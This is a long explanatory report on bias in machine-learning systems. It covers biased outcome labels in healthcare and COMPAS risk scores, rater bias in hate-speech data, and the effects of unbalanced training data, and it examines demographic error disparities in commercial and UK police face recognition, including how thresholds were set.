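Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, prove that leaving out an input generally improves predictions of the truth if, with the other inputs held fixed, that input is positively correlated with the proxy and negatively with the truth, or the reverse. Using a synthetic version of the hospital data, they also compared a model that predicted costs from all 150 inputs with one that used only the 128 describing current health. The smaller model found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it selected more black patients, whatever the size of the programme.

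This qualifies advice from Obermeyer and others' *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, which *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) quotes. The playbook tells auditors to look at what an algorithm predicts instead of its inputs, because a biased target will bias the result whatever the inputs are. The target matters most, but a developer who cannot change it can still reduce the damage by choosing inputs carefully.

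### What the COMPAS dispute measured

ProPublica and Northpointe, which developed the COMPAS risk score, disagreed about which error rates should be equal, but both used arrests to decide who had reoffended. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, following Northpointe's guide for users. Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those with a new arrest, it had rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

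Northpointe's reply is in effect an equal-score test with arrest as the outcome. In ProPublica's data, police rearrested 63% of the black defendants and 59% of the white defendants whom COMPAS had rated medium or high risk. If police catch a smaller share of white reoffenders, as the surveys on drugs suggest, similar arrest rates could conceal more reoffending by white defendants, and the score would be too harsh on black defendants. The score would be too lenient on black defendants if police catch a smaller share of black reoffenders, as in many of the assault records. Suresh and Guttag add that COMPAS used earlier arrests, including those of friends and family, as inputs, so the same problem affects both the inputs and the outcome.

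Nobody has a list of the crimes these defendants committed, but researchers can calculate how much undetected crime would change the conclusions. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova did this for COMPAS. The rearrest rate was about 12 percentage points higher for black defendants, and some people attribute the unequal error rates to that difference. The researchers asked what would follow if another 12% of white defendants had reoffended without getting caught, which would make the true reoffending rates equal.

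Their formulas, applied to ProPublica's counts, give a range for each error rate, depending on how COMPAS had scored the undetected offenders. It would have rated between 4% and 29% of white defendants who did not reoffend as medium or high risk, well below the 45% for black defendants. It would have rated between 37% and 60% of white reoffenders as low risk, above the 28% for black reoffenders. The error rates would therefore have differed even if both groups had reoffended equally often. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that police caught every black reoffender and arrested no innocent people. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a processing error in the counts had raised the overall rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, though it hardly affected the false positive and false negative rates.

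### Ratings of toxic speech

Websites use classifiers to find abusive posts, and the labels used to train them are usually the opinions of people paid to read examples. The main problem here is false labels rather than missing ones. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues found that widely used hate-speech datasets linked features of African American English with toxicity. Models trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in that dialect offensive, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found the same tendency in classifiers trained on each of five sets of labelled tweets.

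A difference in rates could partly reflect what people were writing about. Sap and colleagues' experiment avoids this problem. When they told raters which dialect a tweet was probably in, the raters were significantly less likely to call it offensive, so the label depended on what the rater knew about the writer as well as on the words. This doesn't prove that the judgements raters made with this information were right, since some raters may have been afraid of seeming prejudiced.

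Hiring raters of a different race may not solve the problem. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), raters who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate posts in African American English as racist, but the raters' race made no difference. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, kept the original labels and trained a classifier to ignore signs of the dialect. It wrongly flagged far fewer posts in African American English and lost little accuracy overall. The small loss is not a great worry, because a classifier that no longer reproduces the raters' mistakes will score lower on a test set labelled by the same kind of raters.

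### Working with an imperfect label

Developers often have to use a proxy, and some proxies are better than others. Predicting cost was defensible for the hospital programme, which existed partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries had used cost to judge the ten most widely used algorithms of this type. Criminologists defend arrests for violent crime as a proxy by arguing that officers have less discretion over them and that the racial mix of people arrested roughly matches what victims report. The figures from the 16 states weaken this defence but do not refute it, because the match was always approximate and the gaps for murder and rape are small.

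A developer can also narrow the label, for example to arrests for violent crime. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) notes that many risk tools still count drug arrests, despite the known bias in them. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) adds that someone unlikely to commit a violent crime may be very likely to be arrested again for drug possession, so a label that covers both obscures the danger a judge cares about. But violent crimes are rarer, which leaves a model much less to learn from. One of ProPublica's samples had 2,809 people with a new arrest of any kind among 6,172 defendants, while the sample for violent crime had 652 among 4,020.

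Where the truth is expensive to record, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest recording it for a small subset of people, which may be too small to train a model but large enough to compare labels or inputs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a related idea on the hospital data. It uses a method called AEquity to compare total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as possible labels in a sample of 1,024 patients, half black and half white. This sample, about 3% of the available data, was enough to identify the least biased of the three labels. But AEquity can only be used to choose among recorded outcomes.

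For most crimes no such subset exists. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) uses national surveys of drug use and crime victims to estimate the share of offences that lead to arrest in each group, then divides arrests by that share. Ten arrests imply 200 offences if 5% of offences lead to arrest, but only 100 if 10% do, so a small error in the surveys can greatly change the result. Auditors can instead try a range of assumptions, as in the COMPAS calculation, although *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) warns that unrealistic assumptions produce a false sense of security. If plausible assumptions lead to different verdicts, the data cannot show whether the score is fair.

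A court may still be right to use the score despite that uncertainty. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* argues that an imperfect tool has to be compared with the other feasible options. A judge who decides without a score also sees a defendant's arrests but not the offences that went undetected.

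## How a skewed dataset produces unequal errors

Even when every label is correct, a model can make more errors about people who appear rarely in its training data, or who appear mostly with one label. Researchers can measure this effect by changing the make-up of the dataset, retraining the model and comparing the results.

### From few examples to more mistakes

A model estimates patterns from examples, and the typical error of an estimate falls with the square root of the number of examples. Adding 1,000 examples to a group that has 100 cuts that error by about 70%, while adding 1,000 to a group that has 10,000 cuts it by about 5%. The smaller group's shortage of examples only affects patterns peculiar to that group, though. If the same signs indicate an illness in everyone, the model can learn them from the larger group.

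A skewed dataset can also produce unequal errors when a model applies one rule to everyone. Suppose a blood marker indicates disease above 50 in group A and above 40 in group B, and 95% of the examples come from A. A model trained to use a single cut-off will place it near 50, because a lower one would cause many false alarms in A and prevent few missed cases in B. The model will miss every patient in B whose reading lies between 40 and 50. A model given each patient's group can use two cut-offs, but it needs enough examples from B to estimate the second.

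Face recognition software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and reports a match if the score exceeds a threshold. Kolla and Savadamuthu (2022), in *The Impact of Racial Distribution in Training Data on Face Recognition Bias*, trained the same network on different mixtures of faces that their dataset labels African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. When the training data included all four groups, using one threshold for everyone instead of the best one for each group lowered average accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, to 95.1%. When the training data included no African faces, using one threshold lowered average accuracy by 5.1 points, to 86.6%.

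Finally, a model tends to give the commoner answer when the evidence is weak. The reasoning follows Bayes' rule:

odds after seeing the picture = odds in the training data × strength of the evidence

Suppose the training pictures of cooking show two women for every man, and the details of a blurred new picture are 1.5 times as likely if the cook is a man. The odds are still 2 to 1.5 in favour of a woman, a 57% chance, so the model labels the cook a woman. Training for accuracy encourages this label because it is right more often than wrong for pictures like this one, but every mistake it causes is a man labelled as a woman.

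### How a majority becomes near unanimity

*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) measured this effect in imSitu, a collection of web pictures labelled with an activity and the people and things involved. Men were 33% of the cooks in the training pictures but only 16% of the cooks in the model's predictions for new pictures. The 33% and 68% in the paper's abstract are the gaps between women's and men's shares, in percentage points, in the training pictures and the predictions respectively. Researchers call such a widening of the gap *bias amplification*.

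A simplified example comes close to these numbers. Take 300 pictures of cooking, 200 of women and 100 of men, and suppose the model can make out the person in half of each group. It labels those 150 pictures correctly, as 100 women and 50 men. It has no evidence for the other 150, so it labels them all "woman", the likelier answer. The labels now show 250 women and 50 men, so a two-to-one majority has become five to one. The model has mislabelled half the men and none of the women. If it could not make out anybody, it would label all 300 "woman".

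The model could preserve the original balance by labelling a random two-thirds of the unclear pictures "woman" and the rest "man". But it would then label only about 56% of them correctly, compared with 67% if it labelled them all "woman".

The real model predicted the activity and the participants together, so it could also have lowered men's share by labeling some pictures of men cooking as a different activity. Weak evidence was common, since the model named both the activity and a participant correctly only about 24% of the time.

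Cooking was an extreme case. Across 212 activities, the share of the sex already in the majority grew by 5 points on average, though it grew in fewer than half of them. The average increase was larger, at 7.2 points, for activities in which one sex made up more than 70% of the people. Men's share of people "serving" fell from 40% to 12%, and their share of people "tuning" something rose from 88% to 100%. In a second collection, which the researchers used to study objects that appear with people, the average increase was 3.6 points.

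Zhao and colleagues then adjusted the predictions to keep men's share of each activity within 5 percentage points of their share in the training data. On test pictures, the adjustment removed 40.5% of the average amplification for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy. However, men's share of the cooks rose only to 20%, and removing all the amplification would still have left the predictions with the training data's two-to-one skew.

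### Changing only the sex balance of chest X-rays

An experiment that varies only the mix of people gives better evidence about cause. For *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020), Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues trained networks to recognise 14 chest conditions in X-rays from a US collection of 30,805 patients. They made women 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training data, keeping its size and the number of images showing each disease constant. They repeated the experiment 20 times with different random selections and tested every model separately on men and women.

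They scored each model by its *AUC*, the chance that it ranks a random image with the disease above a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Models trained on one sex did worse on the other. Even when a sex made up a quarter of the training data, the average score for that sex was significantly lower than with a balanced set. The researchers found the same tendency with two other network designs and a second collection of X-rays.

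Models trained on equal numbers of men and women did about as well on women as models trained only on women, and the same was true for men. Replacing half the images of women with images of men did not significantly reduce performance on women, probably because much of what a network needs to learn about a diseased lung is the same in both sexes. The researchers attribute the remaining difference to anatomy visible in the images.

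A dataset with equal numbers of men and women can still be skewed if most of the sick patients are men. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* tested this with photoacoustic scans, which use light and sound to image tissue. In its training sets, disease was equally common in both sexes, two or five times as common in men, or found only in men. A model trained on skewed sets like these can use signs of a patient's sex as a shortcut to the diagnosis, and the study attributes the sex bias it found to such shortcuts. The test pool had only 40 cases, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, an auditor should count men and women separately among the sick and the healthy.

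### Balanced faces, unbalanced accuracy

Kolla and Savadamuthu trained 16 models. Their balanced dataset had 7,000 people in each of the four groups. They tested each model on 12,000 pairs of photographs per group, and the model had to decide whether each pair showed the same person. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions for six of the models.

| Training data | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian |
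|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four groups equally | 94.9 | 94.4 | 97.0 | 95.5 |
| No African faces | 83.1 | 93.3 | 96.0 | 94.2 |
| No Asian faces | 93.8 | 85.6 | 96.3 | 94.5 |
| No Caucasian faces | 93.6 | 93.9 | 92.1 | 94.7 |
| No Indian faces | 94.2 | 94.7 | 96.6 | 92.1 |
| Larger set, 76% Caucasian | 96.8 | 96.4 | 99.0 | 97.3 |

Leaving a group out of the training data always reduced performance most on that group's faces, with losses ranging from 3.4 points for Indian faces to 11.8 for African faces. The smaller amount of training data cannot explain these losses, since performance on the other groups usually fell far less. The model trained on equal numbers from each group still performed best on Caucasian faces.

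The larger set had about 5 million pictures, four times as many as the balanced one, and gave better results for every group. Only 2.6% of it was Indian, so it had fewer than half as many Indian faces as the balanced set, yet accuracy on Indian faces rose by nearly two points. Whether the larger set gives fairer results depends on the measure. The spread between groups in percentage points was about the same for both models. But the model trained on the balanced set made 1.9 times as many mistakes on Asian pairs as on Caucasian pairs, and the model trained on the larger set made 3.7 times as many.

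In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) compared 89 racial mixtures of training data. Every training set had 5,000 people with 18 pictures each, which separated the effect of balance from that of size. An even split gave 71.7% accuracy on African faces and 80.7% on Caucasian faces. When the African share was 30% and the other groups had 23.3% each, accuracy was 73.0% on African faces and 79.3% on Caucasian faces. Average accuracy stayed at 74.8%, and the variance between the four groups fell from 13.5 to 8.2. The gap therefore narrowed partly because the model got worse at recognising Caucasian faces.

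Chance probably explains some of that improvement, because results for neighbouring mixtures vary erratically. A broader pattern is more convincing. Giving African, Asian or Indian faces 40% of the data produced a lower variance than the even split, while giving Caucasian faces 40% raised it to 16.5.

The way researchers prepare the pictures can matter as much as the racial mix of the dataset. Gwilliam and colleagues found that models trained only on Caucasian faces recognised Asian faces more accurately (76.4%) than models trained only on Asian faces did (71.8%). Kolla and Savadamuthu drew on the same training and test collections and found the opposite, with 77.7% accuracy for the Caucasian-trained models and 89.2% for the Asian-trained ones. Kolla and Savadamuthu had cropped and aligned every face in the same way. In the study by Gwilliam and colleagues, Asian faces filled more of the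 frame in the training pictures than in the test pictures, which may have made the Asian training data less useful.

Other experiments count against a simple link between a group's numbers in the training data and accuracy for that group. *Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race* (2019) examined a model whose training data had five or six Caucasian people for every African American. The model separated matching from non-matching pairs at least as well for African Americans as for Caucasians. But when the same threshold was applied to both groups, African Americans had more false matches and fewer missed matches. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) describes how Albiero and colleagues trained networks on equal numbers of men and women, with equal numbers of pictures, and still found differences in accuracy between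 the sexes.

One possible reason is that people who share a label differ, so one example can't simply replace another. In *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories*, Neto, Damer and colleagues (2025) used software to score how strongly each face resembled each of four ethnic categories, then removed people from the dataset until the categories' total scores were closer to equal. Models trained on the result were fairer and more accurate than models trained on sets of similar size with equal numbers of people per label. However, the method depends on how the software represents a typical Asian or African face, so it inherits any faults in the categories.

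Another reason is the threshold. Systems in use set it high enough that false matches are very rare, so the error rate depends on the few strangers who look most alike. If the similarity scores of strangers have the same average in two groups but are spread 20% more widely in one, a threshold that lets through one false match per 1,000 pairs in the narrower group will let through about five in the other. Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, argue that balancing the data can improve the averages without correcting these extremes. Their training method pushes apart the scores of the most similar-looking strangers within each group, and it reduced disparities more than balancing did. They also warn that choosing the best threshold separately for each group, as many studies do, makes a system look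 fairer than it would be in use.

### Leaving people out compared with mislabelling them

Ceccon and colleagues compared under-representation with two other faults, biased labels and inputs that reveal a person's group. They used seven datasets, five tables of facts about people or communities and two sets of medical images. They damaged the training data in a controlled way, left the test data unchanged, and repeated each experiment ten times.

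To create under-representation, they removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data. To create label bias, they changed 20%, 80% or all of that group's positive labels to negative. Changing 20% leaves 80% of the group's true cases recorded, a plausible rate for an underdiagnosed condition. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the two groups' true positive rates (the share of real positives that the model found).

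| Prediction, and groups compared | Original data | Group removed | 20% of labels changed | All labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, by sex | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| High income, by marital status | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 |
| No reoffending (COMPAS data), by race | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| Low local crime, by race | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 |
| Employment, by race | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Good credit, by age | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 |
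| Chest disease, by sex | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Skin growths, by skin tone | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 |

Removing 80% of the disadvantaged group changed no gap by more than 3 points. Removing the whole group widened the gap significantly in only two cases, income by sex and chest disease, while changing a fifth of the labels did so in four. Results were broadly similar with other models and other measures of fairness, and the researchers conclude that the literature overemphasises under-representation in training data.

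The damage from false labels depended on how easily a model could infer group membership. None of the models received it as an input, but other inputs can act as proxies for it. To measure how easily the group could be inferred, the researchers trained a second model to predict it from the inputs. Its AUC was above 0.93 for the two income comparisons, local crime and chest disease, and below 0.7 for employment and reoffending.

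Suppose all the false labels belong to women. If the model can recognise women from their jobs and family relationships, it will learn to give them lower scores. Otherwise it will spread the error over both sexes, so the gap will hardly change, but the model will find fewer real positives among men too. This happened with the COMPAS data, where changing all the labels left the gap at 15 points. Removing the most revealing inputs from the income data one at a time steadily reduced the effect of false labels on the gap.

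The researchers also combined the faults. In six of the eight comparisons with a fifth of the labels changed, leaving the group out altogether gave a smaller gap than including it. They infer that adding badly labelled people can be worse than adding nobody. The evidence is thin, because in five of those six cases the difference was smaller than its standard deviation.

The main result is more reliable, but it has limits. Removing 80% of a group and changing 20% of its labels can't be treated as changes of equal size, because no common scale measures both. The experiments also started from each dataset's existing mix and only removed people, so they could not show what raising a small group to an equal share would do. The "unbiased" test data were random samples of the original datasets, so they kept any faults in the original labels, such as the use of arrests to measure reoffending.

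The face experiments, in which leaving a group out lowered accuracy for that group by up to 12 points, are compatible with this study. Education and working hours probably predict income in much the same way for most groups, so a model can learn the pattern for one group from the others. Telling two similar faces apart may depend on details that are rare in other groups' faces. Chest X-rays fall somewhere in between. Ceccon and colleagues used the same American X-rays as Larrazabal and colleagues and also found that removing women from the training data made the model worse for women. The researchers warn against treating their findings as a reason to neglect inclusion.

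### What an auditor can infer from a disparity

The skin-cancer study by Morales-Forero and colleagues shows how hard it is to trace a disparity to its cause. They trained five models mostly on images of lighter skin and tested them in Bogotá. When one of the models, ResNet50, classified a growth as malignant, it was right 90% of the time on lighter skin and 48% of the time on darker skin.

About 30 points of that 41-point difference come from base rates, the share of growths in each group that were malignant. The published results imply that 79 of the 107 growths on lighter skin were malignant, compared with 19 of the 58 on darker skin. If the model's error rates on darker skin had matched those on lighter skin, 60% of its positive reports on darker skin would have been correct. The model found 70 of the 79 malignant growths on lighter skin and 15 of the 19 on darker skin, a difference the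 study did not find significant. According to the study's text, all five models detected a smaller share of malignant growths on darker skin, but in its table one of them, MobileNetV2, detected 95% on darker skin and 90% on lighter skin.

The researchers blame the training data because the disparities appeared in all five network designs. But pictures that are harder to classify could produce the same pattern, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations because every model learned from the same collection. Ceccon and colleagues did vary the data in their test on skin growths. Removing all the darkest-skinned patients widened the gap by 2 points, which was not statistically significant. Those patients had been only 14% of the data, though, so adding many more might still help.

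An auditor who finds a disparity can report it as a fault in the system, whatever the cause. To attribute it to unbalanced data, someone has to retrain the model on a different mix of examples and keep everything else the same. If a group's error rate keeps falling as examples of that group are added, collecting more should help. If the error rate has levelled off, the auditor should check image quality, labels and the decision threshold.

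Equal numbers of records from each group may not remove the disparity. Gwilliam and colleagues write that balancing the training data can contribute to balanced results but is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for them. When a developer has only a few well-labelled records from a disadvantaged group, Ceccon and colleagues recommend prioritising them for testing over training, since a small number may do little to improve the model but can still reveal that it fails.

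## Measuring bias in deployed face recognition

Outside auditors can only run a commercial face recognition product on photographs of people whose identity or sex they already know, and count the errors. They cannot retrain it on a different mix of faces. The kind of error they count depends on what the product does.

### Three tasks and a threshold

*Classification* software takes one photograph and assigns it to a category, such as male or female. Its mistakes are wrong labels.

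*Verification* software compares two photographs to decide whether they show the same person, for instance when somebody unlocks a phone. It converts each photograph into a list of numbers describing the face instead of assigning it to a built-in category for that person. It then calculates a similarity score from the two lists and compares the score with a threshold. The scores are not probabilities, and vendors use different scales, so a threshold of 0.8 may be strict for one product and meaningless for another.

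*Identification* software compares one photograph with every photograph in a database. It can fail to return someone who is in the database, or return the wrong person. The usual measure of wrong matches is the *false positive identification rate*:

FPIR = (searches for people not in the database that return a match) / (all searches for people not in the database)

The share of reported matches that are wrong also depends on the base rate, which here is the share of searches that are for people in the database.

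Raising the threshold reduces false matches but makes the software miss more correct ones. Some investigators use no threshold and ask for, say, the 50 most similar faces. Any search for someone who isn't in the database then returns 50 wrong people, and whether one of them is misidentified depends on the officers who review the list.

### Gender Shades and the vendors' response

In *Gender Shades* (2018), the best-known audit of face analysis, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial services that classify faces by sex, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company behind Face++. Existing test collections contained few dark-skinned women, so the researchers gathered photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They divided the politicians into four groups by sex and skin tone (lighter or darker on the Fitzpatrick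 scale).

All three services made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), with the same photographs and two more companies. The table gives error rates.

| Service | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
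| Microsoft | 20.8% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.8% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 0.3% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Amazon | not tested | not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% |

Tossing a coin would give an error rate of about 50%, so a rate of 35% is very poor. The three companies in the first audit had improved a lot by 2018, while the two companies added in the second audit did about as badly as the others had in 2017. This suggests that public criticism prompted the improvement. Some of the improvement may be specific to these photographs, though, because the second audit reused them.

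In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) object that two studies of black women, often cited as evidence about face recognition, had tested only software that guesses sex. NIST had tested recognition itself. A product could be poor at guessing a woman's sex and still be good at telling her apart from other women.

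### NIST's test of 189 algorithms

NIST used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people to test 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers. The photographs came from American police mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. The mugshots had race labels. For the other collections, NIST used country of birth as a rough substitute for race and included only 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

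False positive rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, compared with a factor of less than 3 for false negative rates. On the immigration application photographs, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for Eastern Europeans. On the American mugshots, they were most common for American Indians. False positives were also more common for women than for men, and for children and old people than for middle-aged people.

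Some algorithms developed in China reversed part of this pattern, with low false positive rates for East Asian faces. Their developers may have trained them on more East Asian faces, although NIST did not control or compare the training data. A few developers submitted highly accurate identification algorithms with no detectable difference in false positives, so the technology does not inevitably produce these disparities.

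False negatives depended heavily on the photographs. On mugshots, algorithms most often failed to match Asian and American Indian people. On the border photographs, which were of lower quality, they more often failed to match people born in Africa and the Caribbean. Grother and colleagues attribute the difference to image quality, pointing out that police take mugshots with equipment designed to work well for all races.

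Like Linghu and colleagues, they object to studies that set a separate threshold for each group. Separate thresholds can hide the larger disparity, which is in false positives. The international standard for such tests, ISO/IEC 19795-10, recommends a single threshold, and operators usually use one.

### Why some strangers match too easily

NIST still tests algorithms as companies submit them. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes a test that searches a database of about 350,000 people from four regions. In its examples, the false positive identification rate is about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 19 times as high for West African women. It also cites results where no group's rate is more than three times that of Eastern European women. A buyer can therefore reduce the disparity considerably by choosing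 a different product.

These ratios partly reflect the makeup of the database, which holds 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. A woman is more likely to be falsely matched when the database holds more women from her group. If false matches occur only within a group and in proportion to its size, correcting for group size lowers the ratio of 200 to about 60 and raises the ratio of 19 to about 50. This correction is rough, but it shows why NIST warns against applying the figures to other databases.

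For verification, NIST avoids the problem by comparing pairs of strangers directly. Both people in a pair have the same sex, age group and region of birth. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that 3 in 100,000 pairs match falsely overall. It then compares the false match rates of women with those of men, people over 65 with those of young adults, and people from Africa and Asia with those of Eastern Europeans. The disparities persist in the latest results, according to *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026).

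NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes false positives mainly to the anatomical similarity of faces, and notes that they occur even with perfect photographs. It adds that an algorithm can give higher similarity scores to a group's faces because the group was under-represented in its training data. These explanations are compatible, because a network calculates similarity from the facial differences it learned to use, and it may not learn the ones that distinguish people in a group with few training examples.

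Several Chinese algorithms had low false positive rates for East Asians, which anatomy alone cannot explain. If East Asian faces simply differed less from one another, those algorithms should also have had high rates. The gap in false positive rates between women and men is harder to interpret. Grother and colleagues found it across algorithms and image collections, which is consistent with either an anatomical cause or a shortage of women in most developers' training data.

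False negatives have other causes, such as a badly lit photograph of a person with dark skin, or a camera set at the wrong height for a tall or short person. An operator can fix these with better lighting and cameras, but those changes do little to reduce false positives.

### The UK Police National Database

British police forces share intelligence through the Police National Database. Officers can use it to compare a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a security camera or a phone, with about 19 million custody photographs, which police take of people they detain. Forces make about 25,000 such searches a month, according to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The Home Office bought the search software from Cognitec.

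The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to test it. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test, which used photographs of 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets). The laboratory built a database of about 180,000 custody photographs, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, black and white men and women. It ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in the database and 3,914 for volunteers who were not.

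At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive identification rate was 0.04% for white volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for black volunteers. It was 9.9% for black women and 0.4% for black men. For each threshold, the table shows how many of 1,000 searches for people not in the database would return somebody else.

| Person searched for | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
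| White | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 24 | 116 |
| Asian | 0 | 2 | 40 | 186 | 437 |
| Black | 0 | 6 | 55 | 237 | 510 |
| Black women | 0 | 12 | 99 | 385 | 716 |
| Black men | 0 | 0 | 4 | 62 | 268 |
| *Share found when in the database* | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

At 0.8, a search for a black woman who is not in the database returns a false match about one time in ten. The test included only 60 black women, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 15%. The figure for white volunteers is even less certain because its standard error is as large as the figure itself, as would be expected if one volunteer had produced all the false matches. The results establish a large disparity but are too uncertain to give a precise ratio.

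A threshold of 0.9 eliminated false matches but not every disparity. Among the volunteers who were in the database, the software found 98% of Asian volunteers, 91% of white volunteers and 87% of black volunteers.

A false match in this kind of search harms someone in the database, who may become a suspect because they resemble the person in the picture. The two usually belong to the same demographic group, so who the police search for also affects who is at risk. With equal numbers of searches for each group and a threshold of 0.7, black women made up 37% of the top-ranked false matches. When the National Physical Laboratory reweighted the searches to match arrests in England and Wales, black women's share fell to 9%. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people searched for can matter more than bias in the algorithm.

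Even so, black women made up only about 1% of those arrests. Asian men made up 7% of arrests but 27% of the false matches, while white men made up 69% of arrests but 29% of the false matches. The algorithm therefore shifted the risk substantially from white men to other groups.

The real database is also about 100 times larger than the test database. If each comparison of two strangers had a 1 in 10 million chance of a false match, a search of 180,000 photographs would return at least one false match about 2% of the time, and a search of 19 million would do so about 85% of the time. NIST cautions that some products do not search by simple pairwise comparison, so this arithmetic does not apply to all of them. Still, a low error rate in a small database does not guarantee a low one in a large database at the same threshold.

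The real database is not balanced either. If its photographs are divided among groups in the same proportions as the arrests, it has about six times as many pictures of black women as the test database, but more than 400 times as many of white men. White men would therefore have many more lookalikes than in the test. The ratio of false matches between the groups may be smaller in real searches than in the laboratory, even if every group gets more of them.

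### How police set the threshold

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey describe what happened next in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, using documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council. The council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the order the next month, after forces complained about getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

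Nobody has published how many of the lost leads were correct. If police pictures behaved like the test photographs and the higher threshold was 0.9, the remaining 14% would all be correct. The software would still find 92% of the people who were in the database, so about 15% of searches would be for such people. Around 41 of the original 56 percentage points would then have been false matches, and forces would have lost very few correct leads. But pictures from security cameras are often blurred or taken from above, and they can get low scores even when the match is right. A higher threshold would then have removed many correct leads too. Police could have found out how many by following up a sample of the lost leads.

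The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. But the Home Office says that, at the police's setting, the algorithm finds over 99% of people who are in the test database. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, where the disparities are large. The Home Office describes the algorithm as more likely to include some groups incorrectly "in a limited set of circumstances".

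Neither the Home Office nor the police told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, until late 2025. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls this disappointing, given the ICO's regular contact with both. The APCC, which represents elected police and crime commissioners, concluded that police had used the technology "without adequate safeguards in place".

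The Home Office's main defence is that people check the results. A trained operator looks at the faces the software returns, an investigator reviews any match the operator confirms, and both must look for other evidence. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people police had questioned after a false match.

The police inspectorate for England and Wales examined these checks and published its findings in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, reports that some investigators did not know that a match is only a lead and not evidence. Some made too few further enquiries, and in a small number of cases officers relied so heavily on a match that they acted inappropriately. Inspectors also found blurred search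 pictures and pictures with several faces. Forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted, which exposes the people in them to false matches. Human review evidently reduces the harm from a biased algorithm, but less reliably than the Home Office had suggested.

### The replacement algorithm and the planned law

The Home Office chose an algorithm from Idemia for its new matching service. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested it on the same volunteers and nearly the same database. On Idemia's scale, the highest score for a wrong person was 3,051 and the lowest for the right person was 3,981. Any threshold between those scores found everyone who was in the database and produced no false matches, for any group.

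Differences reappeared outside that range. At a threshold of 2,010, 9.1% of searches for black women who were not in the database returned a false match, compared with 3.2% for white women, though the laboratory did not find the differences by ethnicity and sex statistically significant at that setting. At 7,727, the algorithm found 90.2% of the black women in the database and 95.3% of the black men, a statistically significant difference.

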